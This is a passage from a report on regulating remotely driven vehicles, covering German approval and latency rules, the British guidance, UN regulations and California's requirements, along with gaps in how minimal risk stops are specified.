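3. The authority may have the vehicle driven there at different times of day and in different weather and traffic.
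4. It examines places where reception is doubtful, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, and checks what the vehicle does when it crosses the border of the area.
5. It checks under real conditions in the area how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.
6. It can approve the area with restrictions, such as a safety driver for a certain period or a ban on passengers.

The company should use its coverage data to predict where the link will fail as well as how often. Suppose a route has 100 stretches, and the link never fails on 99 of them but fails on 2% of passes through the last one. The average failure rate is only 0.02% per stretch, but with 50 passes a day, a car will stop on that last stretch about once a day. To rule out a 2% failure rate on a particular stretch, the company needs about 150 passes there without a failure.

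The fifth step of the German procedure comes closest to the proposal by Brettin and colleagues to allow remote operation only where the vehicle can stop itself. Coverage data and stopping tests are most useful together. Weak coverage on a quiet, straight street may be acceptable if the car can stop there safely. A railway crossing should stay closed to remote driving if the car can't clear it without the link, even after 150 passes without a failure.

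### What the rules require

The main rules differ in whether they permit remote driving at all.

| Rule | Remote driving | Latency | Automatic minimal risk maneuver | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, StVFernLV | Permitted in approved areas, up to 80 km/h | 0.2 s, with a lower speed above that | Required | Yes, until November 30, 2030 |
| Britain, BSI Flex 1886 | Included in the guidance | No legal limit, since it is guidance | Recommended | No |
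| UN Regulation No. 157 | Not included, since the driver sits in the car | Not applicable | Required if the driver doesn't respond | Yes, for approval in countries that apply it |
| California | Permitted for vehicles with an ADS, if the driver has a permit | Company reports average and maximum | Required for driverless vehicles | Yes |

#### Germany

The German regulation took effect on December 1, 2025. Each remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time and is legally its driver. Both the driver and the station must be in Germany. The vehicle needs automatic emergency braking, which must be separate from the system that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

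Bundesministerium für Verkehr limits the sum of glass-to-glass latency and command latency to 0.2 seconds. If the sum $\tau$ is higher, the station has to calculate and display a lower speed,

$$v_{\text{new}} = v \times \frac{0.2\ \text{s}}{\tau},$$

and the remote driver has to slow down to it safely. The car then travels no farther during the delay than it did in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. At a delay of 0.25 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h.

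For steering, this matches the rule Ji and colleagues derived, but for braking it is stricter than necessary. With a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s², the car stops in 29 metres from the reduced speed, compared with 38 metres from 50 km/h at the permitted delay.

If the delay stays above the limit after the car has slowed down, the station has to calculate again from the reduced speed. Read literally, this rule would slow a car with a constant delay of 0.25 seconds from 50 to 40 km/h, then to 32 and then to 26. The regulation doesn't specify how often to repeat the calculation.

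The limit also leaves out part of the delay, because the regulation measures command latency only until the command reaches the actuator, not until the wheels or brakes respond. By this definition, the Luxembourg car has a delay of about 228 ms instead of 499 ms, and could drive at 44 km/h instead of 50. With the full delay counted, its speed would fall to 20 km/h. A designer therefore has to measure the response of the steering and brakes separately, even if the car meets the legal limit.

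#### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1886) is government-sponsored guidance on the systems needed for remote operation. It advises that a remotely driven vehicle should be able to stop itself, but because it is guidance, this is not a legal duty. A separate BSI guide, *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025), covers stopping. According to Vehicle Dynamics International, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to lay the foundations for binding rules.

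Germany allows remote driving, but under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, as quoted by DGITM (2024), part of the French transport ministry. This restriction does not apply under the German regulation because the remote driving equipment is added to a vehicle that already has an ordinary approval.

A stop in the lane can be acceptable under the United Nations' Regulation No. 185, which is newer than No. 157 and covers automated driving more broadly.

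#### California and the federal government

California updated its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rules cover vehicles with an ADS of Level 3 or higher, so they are not written for an ordinary car with remote driving equipment.

The California DMV requires a company's safety case to include the average and maximum latency between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and to describe how the company tested whether its operations can tolerate them. This provision sets no latency limit and names only the remote assistant, although delay matters more for a remote driver. A reported maximum means little unless the company also explains how it counts messages that never arrive.

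The company must also explain how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but the rule sets no minimum. The department can respond to problems by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains. The federal measures mentioned earlier, from Senator Markey and those proposed after the San Francisco jams, are nonbinding proposals.

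### Rules that do not specify how good the stop must be

Germany requires a car that loses a link it needs to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without endangering other road users. Read literally, this requirement would rule out almost any stop in a traffic lane, because such a stop always puts the driver behind at some risk. The definition of the condition is more flexible and calls for a place that is as safe as possible. Neither passage sets a maximum stopping distance, a range of deceleration or an acceptable failure rate.

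The regulation also allows the stopping system to be less automated than German law requires a highly automated car to be. A company could therefore argue that braking in a straight line is enough on a suitable road, but an authority that has read the rear-end simulations could disagree. State law determines which authority approves an area, so German states might reach different decisions about the same stop.

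California has a similar gap. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules for commercial service, requires a description of how a driverless vehicle can "safely come to a complete controlled stop" after a dangerous ADS failure. The description must include moving out of the active lanes "to the extent practicable". The Stanford critique of the minimal risk condition applies here, because a car that can't detect the shoulder might satisfy this rule by stopping in its lane. The safety case must also show that the ADS poses no "unreasonable risk", which Covington notes the rules don't define.

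UN Regulation No. 157 is more precise about braking and lane changes, but it was written for cars with someone in the driver's seat. A regulator could set similar limits for remotely driven cars, such as how long a car may travel without control and how far it may stray from its lane.

Germany is likely to collect data that could help set rules for remote driving. Whenever a remotely driven vehicle loses its link or starts to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, it must store data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after it, including its speed, deceleration and latency. The company must send these data to the federal motor transport authority immediately. It must also pay for or otherwise arrange an independent scientific evaluation, with a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. The first final reports are therefore due in December 2028 at the earliest,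 but interim reports are due every year.
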